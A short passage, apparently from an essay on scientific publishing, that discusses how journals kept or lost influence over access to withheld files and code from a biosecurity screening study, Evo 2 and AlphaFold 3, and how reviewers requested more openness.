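A journal sometimes kept its influence after a preprint was posted. The screening team posted its preprint ten months before publication but withheld the dangerous files, so their release was still open to negotiation. Evo 2 was released in full alongside its preprint, so *Nature* lost its influence over access before peer review had properly started.

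In the two cases where the journals could still decide who got access, the reviewers asked for more openness, requesting the withheld details of the screening study and the code for AlphaFold 3. Reviewers ask for such material because their job is to check whether the results are right. The screening team published more details and set up controlled access to the rest, whereas DeepMind gave the reviewers no code and released it only after a public protest.
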